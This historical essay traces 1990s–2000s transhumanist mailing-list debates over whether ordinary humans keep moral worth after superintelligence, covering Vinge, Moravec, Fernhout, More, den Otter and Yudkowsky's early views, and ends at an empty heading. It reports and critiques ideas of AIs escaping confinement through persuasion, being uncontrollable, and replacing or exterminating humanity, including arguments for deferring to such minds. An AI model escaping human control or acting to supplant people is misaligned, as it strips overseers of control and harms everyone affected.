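# How early transhumanists argued about the worth of ordinary humans after superintelligence

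## The mailing lists and what their members expected

Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to overcome the limits of human biology, such as ageing, death and the fixed capacity of the brain. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, but the present movement took shape in the late 1980s and the 1990s, at first around a group in California and largely by e-mail. Many members thought that minds far more capable than any human's might exist within their lifetimes. They called such a mind a superintelligence, an "SI", a "Power" or a "Mind". From the early 1990s to the mid-2000s they argued about what would then happen to ordinary humans, meaning people who, from choice, poverty or bad timing, had neither moved their minds into computers nor greatly enhanced them. Some members held that such people would keep every claim they have now, others doubted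 it, and a few did not much mind if those claims were lost.

### The magazine, the institutes and the lists

The oldest of the groups grew out of a magazine. Max More, a philosopher who had moved to California from Britain, and his friend Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait of the movement, puts the first run at fifty copies. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for growth. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) says the two men founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, while *The Subculture*, an account of the early Extropians, gives 1990, when the group was growing from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred.

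The Institute ran conferences and sold memberships, but its e-mail list, the extropians list, mattered most. The list dates from 1991, according to the leaflet that More posted as *Extropy Institute information* (1997). The leaflet describes a networking organisation for people who wanted to extend life, raise intelligence, move off the planet, develop artificial intelligence and build a "free and responsible society". It lists artificial wombs, encryption and how to abolish the income tax among the magazine's subjects. The Observer (1995) reported T-shirts, a special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!" Most members were libertarians, some of them strict ones, and this influenced what they thought one person could owe another.

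The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to be open to transhumanists of all political views and, in Bostrom's telling, to make the movement more academically respectable, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in the earlier gatherings. The Association was loosely organised until 2001, when Bostrom met the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker to reorganise it. It then adopted a constitution, and by 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), Bostrom's revision of the Association's question-and-answer document, directly addressed whether posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans with far greater abilities, would threaten humans who had not augmented themselves.

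Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught young writer on artificial intelligence, thought members of the extropians list talked too much and did too little. In April 1999 he announced a separate list for people who wanted to bring about smarter-than-human minds as fast as possible. In its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he restricted membership to people with "time, brains, influence, or money", and promised to relax the standards for millionaires. He also barred discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable, which members were to take back to the extropians list.

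Discussion among these Singularitarians led to the Singularity Institute, which existed by September 2000 and aimed to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky also ran SL4, a mailing list for advanced topics where newcomers could not expect anyone to explain the basics. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", his grade for the most startling ideas about the future. SL4 was active by early 2002, and the groups still had close ties. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, which advertised an online meeting, Yudkowsky thanked the Extropy Institute for the use of its chat server.

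### Uploading, seed AI and the Singularity

Uploading means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain into a computer, and the resulting mind is called an upload. In Bostrom's description, a machine first scans a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and photographing the slices under powerful microscopes, or by sending in microscopic robots that take it apart. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a powerful computer runs the whole structure. If this works, the mind continues with its memory and personality intact, in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive the procedure, which mattered in practice to anyone considering being among the first to upload, because some versions of the scan destroy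 the brain.

A seed AI is a program that starts with moderate intelligence and the ability to rewrite its own code. Each rewrite makes it somewhat smarter and therefore better at the next one, until it becomes superintelligent. The statistician I. J. Good had described the same loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky saw little sense in working separately on longevity, nanotechnology and other problems when one could build a mind able to solve them all.

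Either route could lead to the Singularity, the expected point at which smarter-than-human minds exist and human forecasts of the future stop working. The word's meaning varied somewhat. In the version of *The Extropian Principles* he posted, More (1996) describes a horizon beyond which life will have changed too much, and be changing too fast, for anyone to foresee it, and he attributes the expectation only to "some of us". Bostrom reports that by 2005 people often used the word more narrowly, to mean self-improving AI transforming the world within a very short time, and that many transhumanists expected no such jump.

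Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had given the idea its most influential statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "awake", large networks that awake together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected one of them to succeed within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

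Much of the paper concerns whether anyone could stop or control this, and Vinge thought not. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids the research only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought locking the machine up would also fail. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and sooner or later the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also get the prisoner out. Vinge also distrusted rules built into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more able ones.

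The prisoner in the house is only a human who thinks fast. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought this model misled people. A dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight, and he expected a superintelligence to differ from a person as a person differs from a dog. By this classification, an upload on fast hardware would be superhuman only in the weak sense, at least until it began to alter itself.

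Vinge thought the outcome for ordinary humans could be "pretty bad". The human race might die out physically. He was more frightened by the possibility that minds of roughly human ability would survive as components of greater ones, each narrowed to a single task. He hoped that humans would become their own successors, and that those who remained unaltered would receive "benign treatment", perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Even then, the comfort of unaltered humans would depend on the goodwill of others, and their authority might not be real.

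Vinge had less to say about whether superhuman minds would have that goodwill. He recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", to treat one's inferiors as one would wish to be treated by one's superiors, and admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, since nobody could easily say what the superior party gained. He also saw a difficulty in even the best case. A mind that lives forever has to keep growing or it will end up repeating itself, and once it has grown enough it may have little fellow-feeling even for the person it used to be. Throughout the paper he argued by analogy, mostly from how humans treat animals, and such analogies cannot establish how a designed mind would behave. Yet if he was right that nobody could prevent or confine such minds, the fate of ordinary humans would depend on what those minds wanted.

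### The Extropian Principles

The Extropians had a written statement of their values, which More revised repeatedly with help from the list's members. The version from 1996 had five principles, which grew to seven in the more sober 1998 version. Open Society replaced Spontaneous Order, a principle that praised the free market, and Self-Direction became a principle in its own right. In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) had already planned to replace Spontaneous Order with "Self-Ownership", which would include self-direction.

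The later disputes mainly concern two of the seven principles. Perpetual Progress calls for more intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and expansion into the universe "without end". The introduction to More's *The Extropian Principles* (1998) places humanity within this process, as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". Under Self-Direction, each Extropian decides "in what ways to change or to stay the same" and must respect the same freedom in others, since the principle applies to everyone. More describes this as "trade not domination".

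The two principles are easy to reconcile for people who all want to improve themselves, but less easily for someone who wants to stay as they are. Self-Direction explicitly protects that choice, while Perpetual Progress treats what they have chosen to remain as a phase that intelligence passes through. More's text calls benevolence a virtue, but describes it as a disposition to be helpful and expressly denies that it is an obligation to sacrifice one's own interests. On a plain reading, a posthuman who lived by the Principles would be forbidden to coerce an ordinary human but would have no duty to support one. The Principles are also commitments that people take on, and they give no reason why a machine that had never accepted them should follow them.

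Two other passages by Max More bear on whether people should defer to a superintelligence. He rejected faith in any outside force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", that would solve human problems as a gift, and he wrote that Extropians accept no final intellectual authorities. Neither passage mentions artificial minds, but it is hard to see how someone who accepted them could let a machine decide what humans are worth without at least asking for its reasons.

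Goertzel thought Extropianism was vague on this point. He noted that More hoped for a benevolent superior being, while another hero of the movement, the roboticist Hans Moravec, spoke with detachment about humanity being left behind. Goertzel called this contradiction both the "core weakness" of Extropianism and a source of its energy, and he found the benevolent side "oddly understated". That seems a fair description of the movement, but less so of the 1998 text, which devotes a good deal of space to the respect people owe one another, though much less to helping one another.

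### Who took part

More and Bostrom appear throughout as founders, and Yudkowsky as the person whose views changed most. Moravec, whose *Mind Children* appeared in 1988, was read on the lists more than he wrote to them. Robin Hanson was moving from physics and AI research to economics, and worked out how uploads would affect wages and population. Bostrom called Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden, a "walking encyclopedia". Robert Bradbury was known for the "Matrioshka brain", a design for a computer built around a star. Den Otter, who used only that name, cared mainly about living through the Singularity himself. Samantha Atkins, a software engineer, was one of the most frequent posters, and Lee Corbin was a regular who was particularly interested in personal identity. Ben Goertzel ran an AI company and was close to the Extropians but criticised them. Hughes, who became the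 Association's secretary, wanted a more egalitarian transhumanism than the Extropians did.

### What the archives can show

The public archive of the extropians list begins in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server. Earlier posts were private. Harvey Newstrom, an early member, recalled in 1999 that subscribers had paid to join and could not copy messages to outsiders, and he believed that nobody had kept the early posts. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) replied the same day, under the same title, that he had "practically all of it". The arguments of the first five years, including whatever members made of Vinge's paper when it was new, were therefore in private hands, and little of it became public. One exception is a table of statistics forwarded to another list as *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*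 (NetSurfer, 1994), which records 24 messages from 21 people during a slow period in May and June 1994.

By 2002 the list carried far more messages. *Re: META: List Overposting*, a post from May of that year, counts around 2,100 for January alone and notes that the archive had nothing for March or for the second quarter. Some senders' clocks were wrong, so the index of *Extropians* for August 2000 runs from 1996 to 2036. The easiest way to read the archive is now a searchable version made by a LessWrong user, beyarkay (2026), and presented in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. It began with 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors over some eight years, and grew to 256,000 over twenty years when the list's successor was added. There is a gap of about a year and a half between the old archive and the new one.

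Graps (2000), in *Re: Two Data Points don't make a trend*, estimated that about 30 of some 800 subscribers posted regularly, and warned that the list was sometimes not the most accurate picture of what extropians thought. Sandberg (2002), in *List sociograms*, mapped who replied to whom and found a small core of very busy posters, including Atkins on the day Sandberg examined most closely. Sandberg also found that several of the most influential members were outside this core. A lack of objections to a harsh remark about ordinary humans is therefore poor evidence that the other 770 subscribers agreed with it, since they may have deleted it unread.

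Members also spent little time on the subject. In *META: List Focus*, Sandberg (2001) sorted 117 posts and judged nine to be clearly about extropian ideas. About 70 per cent were banter or dealt with topics such as politics, terrorism and religion. He made the count in early October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and acknowledged that events might have skewed it. A shortage of moral argument on the Singularitarian list would mean even less, because the list's charter forbade such argument.

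The posts were also quick and often joking. Yudkowsky ends his lament for the lost archive by joking that he will now have to shoot Newstrom. Many messages survive only as lines quoted in replies, cut down to what the replier wanted to answer. Newstrom's recollection of the early list survives only as five lines quoted in Yudkowsky's outburst, and its main point turned out to be wrong.

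## Whether it matters if successors replace us

A successor is an artificial or posthuman mind that takes humanity's place as the leading intelligence. People who welcomed the idea usually held some mixture of three views: that successors would be valuable, because their lives and discoveries would be good things for the universe to contain; that their existence would make up for the disappearance of humans; and that humans should therefore accept being replaced.

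The claims that successors would be good, that they would make up for the loss of humans, and that humans should accept being replaced each need their own argument. Most parents think the birth of a child is good, but very few think it makes up for the death of a grandmother. Even someone sure that the gains exceeded the losses would still have to explain why the people about to disappear should go along with it, particularly if there was room for everybody. List members often treated the three claims as one, and so did the roboticist Hans Moravec.

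### Moravec's mind children

Moravec argues that humans inherit some things through DNA and others through culture, which passes from mind to mind by example, language, books and, lately, machines. Culture still needs living people to carry it, but it evolves much faster than genes do and keeps taking over functions that biology used to perform. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he estimates that culture already makes up by far the larger part of us, measured as information. Fully intelligent robots would allow culture to continue without human bodies. Moravec calls this a "genetic takeover" in passages from *Mind Children* (1988) reproduced in the collection *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*. Human DNA would be "out of a job" once culture passed directly from one generation of machines to the next.

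Moravec's prediction about what will carry culture in future becomes a moral argument when he calls the robots "children". He regards them as the offspring of human minds because they will have learned human skills, shared human goals and taken their shape from human values. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot* (1999), he calls them "ourselves in more potent form" and humanity's best hope for a long-term future. He concludes that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

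Moravec described several stages in what he expected to happen to biological humans, and some readers remember only one of them. In *The Universal Robot*, the machines move out into the solar system and leave the Earth as a nature preserve, which they subsidise from space. "Meek humans would inherit the earth", he writes. He adds that our biological heritage will be safe "in libraries at least", which is less reassuring, because a library could still hold the human genome after every human had died.

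*The Age of Robots* (1994), published in the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference, edited by Max More, offers the most generous version. In Moravec's scenario, robot companies pay taxes, and governments distribute the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Robots cannot vote, and their makers build them to obey the law and enjoy serving. Anyone who wants to become a machine or grow far beyond human limits must give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they get enough money to set up a homestead in space.

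Trouble then comes from space, where former humans and stray divisions of bankrupt companies, which Moravec calls "Exes", redesign themselves as they please. As the company divisions alter themselves, the laws built into them matter less and less. An Ex that fails to keep up with its neighbours will probably be eaten, and Moravec thinks this may be the usual fate of humans who stay too long on Earth before becoming Exes.

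Moravec was blunter about the people who never leave when the science-fiction writer Charles Platt interviewed him for *Wired*. In Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), Moravec expects that the machines in space will eventually want the Earth for themselves. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he says, though he expects the takeover to be "swift and painless". The synopsis of *Robot* similarly says that humans might persuade "tame" superintelligences to look after them "for a while", but that the future belongs to the "wild" ones. He therefore forecasts both the retirement and the extinction that follows it.

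Moravec told Platt that he did not consider our replacement by robots a demise. The robots would continue us, he said, and would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes the adults before them extinct. But parents normally die from ageing, not because their children kill them, and transhumanists themselves regarded ageing as a problem to solve. Children are also human, so a parent who dies leaves behind a world with people in it.

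Moravec's argument relies on a family resemblance between us and our successors, but that resemblance is weakest in the wild machines, the ones he expects to outlive us. By his own account, they rewrite themselves under competition, with no human voters to direct them. He partly answers this problem in *The Age of Robots*, where he argues that decency should survive because beings that live for a very long time and remember everyone they have dealt with will benefit from being honest. That may well hold among Exes. It is less clear why a reputation for fair dealing would require kindness to pensioners who have nothing to trade, unless other Exes happened to care about them.

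Moravec also offered Platt a more direct consolation. He said the machines would be curious about their origins and could simulate human civilisation down to the atom using very little of their resources. He added, apparently amused, that they could use data compression to leave out the parts that did not matter. The consolation assumes that enough information about the dead survives, that the machines choose to reconstruct them, and that a reconstruction of a person is that person.

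His other reasons mostly support having successors and do little to justify losing humans. He asked Platt, "More millennia of the same old human soap opera?" and promised far more interesting stories. He also pointed out that humans as they are will sooner or later face something they cannot survive, such as a comet, an unstable sun or an incurable disease. But new stories do not require the old ones to end, especially in a universe he described as so big that its possibilities must exceed anything we can imagine. And the danger from comets is a reason to have some hardier descendants, but we could have them and still keep the original population for as long as it lasts.

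Platt asked about people who did not want any of this. Moravec replied that they would get used to it, and that they would in any case have a choice in the market. They could decide whether to buy a cleaning robot, then whether to upgrade it, and so on up to a robot cleverer than its owner. Each purchase might be voluntary, but nobody ever asks the customer whether humanity should end. In the same interview, Moravec compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. If nobody can prevent replacement, advice to accept it is only advice about how to feel, but if people can influence what happens, they need a better reason to allow it.

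Moravec has not changed his mind. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about an interview he gave at 77, reports him as saying that no species lasts forever and that replacement by AI is a natural succession, not an evil. He now allows that it could end in an Oedipal conflict. He also admits that he made an important mistake in expecting advanced AI to consist of modules whose functions people wrote. Neural networks instead learn their abilities from data, and he thinks this makes them even harder to constrain. If he is right, the comfortable retirement he envisioned for humanity becomes less likely, since it depended on machines that people could program to obey.

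### Fernhout's hydra

Paul Fernhout spent nine months as a visitor in Moravec's laboratory in 1986, while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*. A researcher there told him that intelligent robots would make humans obsolete in about fifty years. Fernhout was frightened because the man thought this was good, was working as hard as he could to bring it about, and was skilled enough to have some chance of succeeding. Around 1992, as a graduate student in ecology and evolution, Fernhout wrote one of the clearest replies to Moravec from the period. He posted it online only in 2008, as *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, so it can have had little influence on the list debates of the 1990s.

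Fernhout objects mainly to the word "obsolete", and his counterexample is the hydra, a freshwater animal about five millimetres long with a simple net of nerves and no brain. Hydra have existed for at least tens of millions of years. They multiply quickly when there is food and can shrink when there is none, and a large brain would probably only get in their way. Cleverer animals have not made them obsolete, and Fernhout doubts that intelligent machines would go to the great effort of exterminating them. "Intelligence is not adaptiveness," he writes. His example undermines the idea that each more advanced form of life replaces the one before it.

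It does less to show that humans are safe, as Fernhout partly recognised. Humans and intelligent machines may want many of the same things, whereas hydra and machines do not. In his worst case, set in the year 10,000, people live inside a machine civilisation as cockroaches live in cities, and the machines call in pest control when humans disrupt their data streams. In his best case, humans build self-replicating space habitats that preserve human and other life. He thought humanity would survive and prosper either way.

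But earlier in the same essay he had described a worse outcome, in which the machines exterminate humans and then quickly die out because the new design proves unstable. He called this "particularly worrisome" but left it out of his worst case. This possibility matters a good deal for the idea that successors would make up for our loss, because they would make up for very little of it if they soon vanished.

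Fernhout also took up the comparison with children. An individual human lives for 120 years at most, but the species has no such limit, and many species have gone on living after giving rise to another, often for longer than their offspring did. He added, "Loving a child doesn't mean you love yourself any less". One can accept everything Moravec says about how wonderful the machines will be, and how much they will owe to us, and still see no reason for humans to give up their place.

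His positive case for human survival is weaker. He holds that "better" only has meaning within a culture, so if our culture says our way of life is better, it is. A machine culture could say the same of itself just as validly. He also predicts that people will resist being replaced, because groups that didn't want to preserve themselves changed or disappeared long ago. That explains why people want to survive, but it doesn't show that they should.

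When Fernhout posted the essay, Bryan Bishop, a younger transhumanist, called it "pretty weak" though not wrong, and told him the extropians had been thinking about these things for decades. Fernhout conceded that he had considered only unaugmented humans and stand-alone machines. Most extropians hoped to become something between the two.

### More and den Otter

In the summer of 1999, members of the extropians list argued over whether to enhance human intelligence or build an AI first. More wrote that, unlike Moravec, he had no interest in being superseded by something better: "I want to *become* something better." Den Otter had just seen Moravec on the Discovery Channel, where Moravec seemed to believe sincerely that it was somehow right for AIs to replace us, and to take comfort in the thought that they would remember us as their parents. Den Otter answered that he "couldn't care less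 about offspring, artificial or biological", because he wanted to experience the future himself. Yudkowsky quoted both remarks in a reply on 1 August and declined to take either side.

The two men rejected replacement for different reasons. More accepted that something better than present humans was possible and desirable, but he objected to being left out of it. His position works only if a person can survive so great a change, which Vernor Vinge had doubted on the same list the previous September. In a post that Robin Hanson forwarded, Vinge compared the coming change to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, he wrote, but the change is so large that the description hardly seems to fit. If More's future self differed from him as much as a child differs from an embryo, there would be less difference between becoming something better and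 being replaced by it. More's principle of Self-Direction suggests a possible answer, that he would at least have chosen each step himself.

Den Otter rejected the idea that one being's good fortune could make up for another's absence. He minded only that he would not be there, however splendid the successors were. His position is consistent and hard to argue someone out of, but it protects nobody else, since a future in which den Otter was the only survivor would satisfy it. He even argued that a superintelligence would need no peers, because it could build more computing modules when it met an obstacle and remove its own desire for company. Max More thought that even "superpowerful and ultraintelligent beings" should gain from cooperation and exchange.

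On the practical question, More and den Otter both preferred enhancing humans to building independent AIs. More's objection covered people who were on their way to becoming posthuman, and den Otter's covered only himself, so neither spoke for ordinary humans who wanted to stay as they were.

### People as insects

Many people supported the case for replacement, or at least for resignation, by arguing that posthumans would stand as far above people as people stand above insects. They usually concluded that humans could no more understand posthumans than an ant can understand a city. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, examined this comparison during a discussion of Vinge's ideas that ran on the extropians list from 6 to 19 September 1998. In *Singularity* (1998), Finney pointed out that insects probably understand nothing and may not be conscious, so their failure to understand us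 is weak evidence that we would fail to understand posthumans. A fair comparison would have to consider which capacities insects do have.

Finney thought that insects have a working model of their surroundings, which evolution has built into their behaviour. A butterfly finds flowers and keeps away from large animals. Humans are large animals that sometimes catch butterflies, so its model of humans is crude but correct as far as it goes. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches do even better and have long thrived around humans. Humans might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without having any idea what posthumans were thinking. Finney suggested that Hanson's arguments from selection and evolution might be predictions of this kind.

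This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can be known about posthumans, but it gives less reason to think humans could defend themselves. People kill cockroaches in enormous numbers, and the species does well anyway because cockroaches are small, numerous and quick to breed, whereas humans are large and breed slowly. Even a person who could predict a posthuman as well as a butterfly predicts a boy with a net, and so knew when to run, might still be caught.

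The comparison with insects also does not show that humans would matter less. People give insects little weight mainly because they doubt that insects feel or want very much. Low intelligence alone is not usually the reason, and nobody thinks a clever person may kill a less clever one. Humans living alongside posthumans would still feel pain, have plans and want to go on living.

Posthumans might have some quality as far above human consciousness as consciousness is above an insect's reflexes. That would be a reason to think they mattered more than we do, but it would not diminish what humans already have. If there was not enough of something for both, it might still count against humans, at least for those who believe that the greater interest should always win. They would have to defend that belief separately, since no measurement of intelligence could establish it.

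Vinge's version of the comparison between humans and animals settles little about what ordinary humans would be worth after superintelligence. He expected a change "on the order of difference between a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-) and a human". Neither animal can follow human affairs, and humans have nearly complete power over both. Yet most people would feel very differently about killing a chimpanzee than about killing a goldfish, so something other than the gap in understanding or power must explain the difference.

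Another member, Michael Lorrey, told those who would fall behind not to feel bad, because there would always be "niches and reservations and uses for individuals of all levels". This is a poor promise of safety, since people on reservations have generally lived at the mercy of whoever drew the boundaries. But Lorrey also suggested that as people advanced, they might come to regard more primitive forms of life as "human" too, provided the two could communicate in some way. Greater intelligence could then widen moral concern. He gave no reason to expect that it would, but he at least didn't assume that a being's moral standing depends on how advanced it is.

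The day after Finney's post, Yudkowsky replied to den Otter in a different thread. Den Otter had claimed that only a handful of people grasped the enormity of what was coming, that most of them were almost certainly transhumanists, and that this gave them a huge advantage. Yudkowsky found this "a bit elitist". He wrote that when it came to thinking, there were rocks, mortals and "Post-Singularity Entities", and that sorting the mortals by intelligence was as silly as sorting the rocks.

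This remark takes away any special standing that clever transhumanists might have claimed over their neighbours, since the difference between den Otter and anyone else is negligible next to a superintelligence. But it would be just as true whether all humans mattered a great deal or none did. Yudkowsky limited it to thinking, and it would be unfair to read it as a theory of moral worth. Still, his belief in this equality did not commit him to protecting the people it covered. Earlier in the same post, he predicted that an attempt to control the Singularity would leave "a world scoured bare", followed by transcendence, and said he might find this outcome acceptable, though too dangerous to risk.

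## Letting a superintelligence decide whether humans should survive

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky was willing to contemplate a world stripped of life because he thought no human could say whether humanity ought to survive. He argued that nobody knows what is right, but that a superintelligence could find out and would then act on it. People should therefore build one soon, he concluded, and not tie it to human wishes. The argument assumes that morality is objective, meaning true regardless of what anyone wants, and that a clever enough mind could discover it.

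### How Yudkowsky came to accept extinction

He was more cheerful at first. In November 1996 he announced his new essay, *Staring Into the Singularity*, to the extropians list. According to the announcement, *Sites* (1996), the essay explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile, and offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He later admitted that he had felt sure then that the Powers would be ethical, and that this meant he would survive and become one of them.

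By September 1998 he had given up the second belief. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but he no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. They might do so even if humans posed no threat, since "simple efficiency may require it". He had come to distrust his earlier philosophy because it suited his wishes so well, and wrote that a good philosophy is one that contradicts you. This is a sensible guard against wishful thinking, but an unwelcome conclusion can also be wrong, and he gave no new evidence that the Powers would need our atoms.

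Yudkowsky offered some consolations. He wrote that all earlier generations had died and that humanity was certain to die within a billion years, and he asked whether it was so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater". Moravec had said similar things, but he thought he knew that replacement was good, whereas Yudkowsky said only that he could accept it. Yudkowsky added that his commitment to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of these outcomes were anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent, so his main reason for wanting it could not have been what it would do for people.

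In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors", as it is for every other species that uses technology. The phrase doesn't distinguish between becoming successors and creating them, a difference that mattered to Max More and den Otter. Yudkowsky argued that most people would grant that something smarter than humans might appear within a few million years, and so might as well accept that technology would produce it within their lifetimes. That argument supports a forecast that successors will appear, but it doesn't show that humanity's role is to bring them about.

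### Acting on an unknown good

In January 1999 James Ganong, a member of the extropians list, wrote that he believed rape, murder and genocide were wrong but could not point to a book that proved it. Yudkowsky replied that the basic fallacy was thinking anybody knew what the objective morality was. "I ain't got a clue," he wrote, adding that if he had one, he would not need superintelligences to give him one.

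Yudkowsky distrusted ordinary moral opinion because evolution had produced it. He had told another member, Paul Hughes, that anyone who put survival first was "embracing a set of genetic puppet strings" (Yudkowsky 1998). He compared goals to eyesight: what we see usually corresponds to physical objects, and he thought our goals might also correspond to something real, so that choosing the wrong goal would be like having a hallucination. We can check what we see by touching or measuring things, but he did not say how anyone could check a goal.

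Yudkowsky admitted that there might be no moral truth at all, but thought he could ignore that possibility when making decisions. Suppose that *p* is the probability that something is really worth doing, and *V(A)* is the value of an action *A* if so. If nothing is worth doing, every action has a value of zero. The expected value of *A* is then:

*p* × *V(A)* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *V(A)*

As long as *p* is above zero, its size doesn't change which action is best, so one may as well act as if something matters. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky wrote that the possibility of a meaningless life "cancels out" of decisions about where to put one's effort. He told Ganong that he assumed only that "some unknown distinction exists" between choices, because he thought nobody could justify assuming more.

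Yudkowsky argued that people could serve the good without knowing what it was by building a superintelligence, which would discover it and pursue it. He called this an "Interim" goal, one to follow until somebody knew better, and he called the whole position Externalism.

His case that a superintelligence could discover moral truth rested largely on the history of ideas. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised April 2001), he pointed out that a Neanderthal could never have understood the debate, and that he himself would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He expected at least as many fundamental arguments to remain undiscovered. That is a good reason to be humble and to listen carefully if a much cleverer mind offers an argument, but any undiscovered arguments need not all lead to the same moral conclusion.

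Yudkowsky also had to show that a superintelligence would act on the truth it found. In *Singularity Analysis*, he claimed that questions of morality are questions of truth, and that truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies. A seed AI would redesign itself many times. Everything else it knew would support goals that had good reasons behind them, but not goals that somebody had merely put there. Once an arbitrary goal faded, nothing would bring it back. He made fun of people who expected their future selves still to enjoy chocolate. He gave an 85 per cent chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, the reasoned goals were certain to win.

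A liking for chocolate is a good test of the argument. A false belief about the world leads to false predictions, which a clever mind will notice, but a liking for chocolate predicts nothing, so no discovery can contradict it. A mind might drop the liking because it interfered with something it wanted more, but that would have little to do with truth.

Yudkowsky thought that three questions would settle what happened to humans: whether superintelligences would need atoms or still care about efficiency, whether they would consider humans valuable, and, if so, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". If they needed atoms but did value humans, people would become posthuman or stay human forever, whichever was more efficient, or perhaps only the "valuable" part of them would remain. If they valued humans and were willing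 to use force, everyone would become posthuman. Without force, people could live in a simulated world until they grew up. Even superintelligences that valued humans would therefore pose some risk to someone who wanted to stay as they were. If superintelligences neither needed atoms nor valued humans, they would probably leave people alone or give them all the computing capacity they wanted. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, but he didn't give them because they changed every month.

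In January 1999, when someone on the list asked for a non-circular definition of objective morality, Yudkowsky suggested "the set of choices made by an SI". By that definition a superintelligence cannot do wrong, so people can't infer how it will treat them from the fact that it is ethical. In another post that month, Yudkowsky described objective morality as an unknown physical object that motivates superintelligences and corresponds approximately to human goals. Unlike the definition, this claim could turn out to be false. If it is true, people already know roughly what objective morality is like, and their wish to go on living may be some evidence about it.

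In the same post, Yudkowsky described a puzzle that he said made his head spin. If the logical thing for superintelligences was to wipe out the mortals who made them, and the mortals could see this, the mortals would never make them. He thought this was one of the few cases where superintelligences might be illogical.

Yudkowsky's reasons for hurrying were mostly separate from the question of whether humans should survive. He told Hughes that as technology improved, a single person with nanotechnology could either destroy the world or start a Singularity. He argued that even a small group that seized control to go slowly would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat. In December 1999 he wrote that the purpose of AI was to end human history "before it gets ugly". Someone who cared only about keeping people alive could agree with this, and he told Hughes that a fast Singularity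 was the best course even from humanity's point of view.

*The Singularitarian Principles* goes further. Yudkowsky wrote that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal everyone could share, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He also required anyone who expected extermination to accept that they would die too. That rules out hypocrisy, but Singularitarians who are willing to die still cannot consent for anyone else. Death from old age also differs from extermination because it usually comes after a long life, and often the person's children live on.

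### Early objections

In December 1998, Yudkowsky told Hughes he was willing to accept that extermination might be ethically correct. He never proposed killing anyone, but he would defer to superintelligences on the question even if he knew everyone would die as a result. He put a 98 per cent probability on the Singularity being good, but only 40 per cent on human awareness being good.

Hughes thought it illogical to prefer a Singularity that might never happen to his own awareness, of which he was far more certain. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that how sure we are that something exists is a different matter from how good it is. He was more certain that the Second World War had occurred than that superintelligence was possible, but he obviously preferred superintelligence. Hughes asked a better question about the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs other species to perfect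 itself. The Borg have much better technology than we do, so would Yudkowsky join them if they arrived that day? A civilisation can be far ahead of ours without being morally better, as the example shows, and people who met one would need some way to judge whether it was.

In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), Dan Fabulich objected to the choice between objective value and no value at all. He wrote that a goal may have value to one agent and to nobody else, and that his own subjective goals were very real to him. If he was right, the possibility that there is no objective morality doesn't cancel out of the calculation, because a person who wants to live would still have a reason to stay alive.

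In a February 1999 exchange with Yudkowsky, another critic argued that complete ignorance about objective value gives people no reason to choose any course of action, since for all they know the search for it could itself be terrible. Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence would promote whatever was valuable, so building one ought to help on almost any theory of value. But that reply works only if a superintelligence would do what was right once it knew what that was, and Bostrom had already questioned this.

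### Bostrom's reply

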